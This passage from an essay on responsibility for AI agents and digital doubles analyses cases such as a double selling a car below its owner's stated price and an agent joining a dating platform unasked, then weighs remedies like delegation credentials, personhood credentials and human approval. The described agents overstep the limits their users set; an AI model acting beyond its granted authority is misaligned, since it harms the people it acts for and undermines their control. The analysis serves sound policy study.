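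The second claim is often the weakest. Nobody could predict the exact message in which Elena's double would drop its price, but language models are known to ignore instructions. Elena could have kept the final decision for herself, and the provider could have built in a price limit that the model could not change. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by AFP, asks whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to. When the records show which, much of the apparent gap disappears, but a real gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the system still caused harm.

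Danaher and Nyholm point out that a double's direct link to a real person makes the problem easier only if that person is responsible for creating and using the double. Chong wasn't responsible for "June Wu", and Angwin wasn't responsible for the advice Grammarly gave under her name. Both were victims, and holding them responsible because of the link would add blame to the harm they had already suffered.

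Responsibility lies with whoever decides to use the system and whoever controls what it does, usually the operator and the provider. The reply relies instead on resemblance, which only affects whom people are likely to blame first, even when someone makes their own double. Comet doesn't resemble its users, yet the Ninth Circuit treated them as the ones accessing Amazon. Elena is answerable for the car sale because she put the double to work, and she would be just as answerable if it had written in a style unlike hers.

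When a stranger makes a digital double of someone, somebody is usually responsible, but finding them is difficult. This is a problem of evidence more than of philosophy. It is also a reason to place duties on the provider, as with Meta's celebrity chatbots.

#### Blame without credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that people who use generative AI face a credit-blame asymmetry. They can easily be blamed for a bad result, because they relied on the system carelessly, but they get little praise for a good one, because they contributed too little to it. If Elena's double sells the car for $9,000, her friends may call her foolish for leaving it unsupervised, but if it gets $11,000, they will probably credit the software.

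The asymmetry affects praise more than money, since Elena would keep the extra $1,000. It matters most to people who hope to build a reputation on a double's work, such as an academic who uses one to write papers. They risk embarrassment over its errors and may struggle to get credit for its successes.

This isn't necessarily unfair, because people can deserve blame just for being careless, but usually need to show skill or effort to deserve praise. Someone who spends weeks testing a double and correcting its mistakes deserves some credit for that work, even if they didn't write the double's best sentence. Someone whose double was made without permission is in a worse position, because they may be blamed without having been careless.

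### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

#### Signed records of authority

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that agents carry digital proof of whom they act for and what they may do. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, which the user issues, sets out the agent's permissions. The proposal extends existing standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another. A website could check the credentials before dealing with the agent, and investigators could consult them later.

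Such a record would have let Amazon tell when Comet was shopping for a real person, which Amazon complained it couldn't do. It would not have ended the dispute, because Amazon also wants to decide which agents may use its site. Since the record would make agents easier to block, companies in Perplexity's position may avoid using one unless websites have to accept properly authorised agents.

The result for Luo would have depended on what he signed. His agent could not have joined MoltMatch if the platform had required permission that specifically mentioned dating. If he had authorised the agent to join any platform it chose, his signature would only have proved that he gave a vague instruction.

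If Elena had issued a record stating that her double may not go below $10,000, Omar would have known that it couldn't accept $9,000, but every buyer would also have learned her lowest price. She could instead issue a record that lets the double negotiate but reserves the final decision to her, which would protect her without weakening her bargaining position.

#### Proof that a real person stands behind an account

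Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose another kind of credential in *Personhood credentials*. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person one credential. People could use it to prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. The website could then limit each person to one account, or require every agent to be linked to a real person.

The credential would have done little to help Chong. Whoever made the "June Wu" profile was probably a real person and could have passed the check. The credential would have made it harder for them to create dozens of similar profiles or return after a ban, but it would not have shown that the woman in the photographs was someone else. Omar would have had the same problem with the stranger selling Elena's car.

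Protecting Chong would have required an identity check, such as the photo ID that Delphi asks for. Such a check removes the anonymity that personhood credentials are meant to preserve. That loss seems acceptable on a site that displays people's faces to possible partners, but much more serious on a forum where people discuss an illness or criticise their government.

A credential would have changed little in the Amazon case, because nobody disputes that real customers were using Comet.

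#### Human approval

The simplest remedy is to make the agent ask its user before it does anything important. This would have saved Elena $1,000, because she would have seen the price before Omar received an acceptance. It would also have kept Luo off MoltMatch if his agent had needed permission to create public profiles. Amazon would still have objected, because it opposes the agent's presence even when the customer carefully checks each purchase.

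The operator or provider still has to decide which acts are important enough to need the user's approval. A spending limit is easy to set, but it would have missed Luo's profile if joining was free. A better rule would also cover acts that are hard to undo, that create an account, or that present the user to strangers. But people who are asked to approve dozens of trivial acts a day are likely to stop reading the requests.

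Approval also shifts responsibility to the user. If Elena clicks "accept" on a screen that clearly shows $9,000, she has agreed to the sale herself and has little reason to complain about the double. A provider could exploit this by asking users to approve everything and then blaming them for whatever went wrong. An approval should count against the user only when the request showed what the agent was about to do, to whom and at what cost.

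None of this would have helped Chong, because the agent was not hers and would have asked somebody else for approval. She needed the site to check whose photographs it was showing and to take the profile down when she complained.
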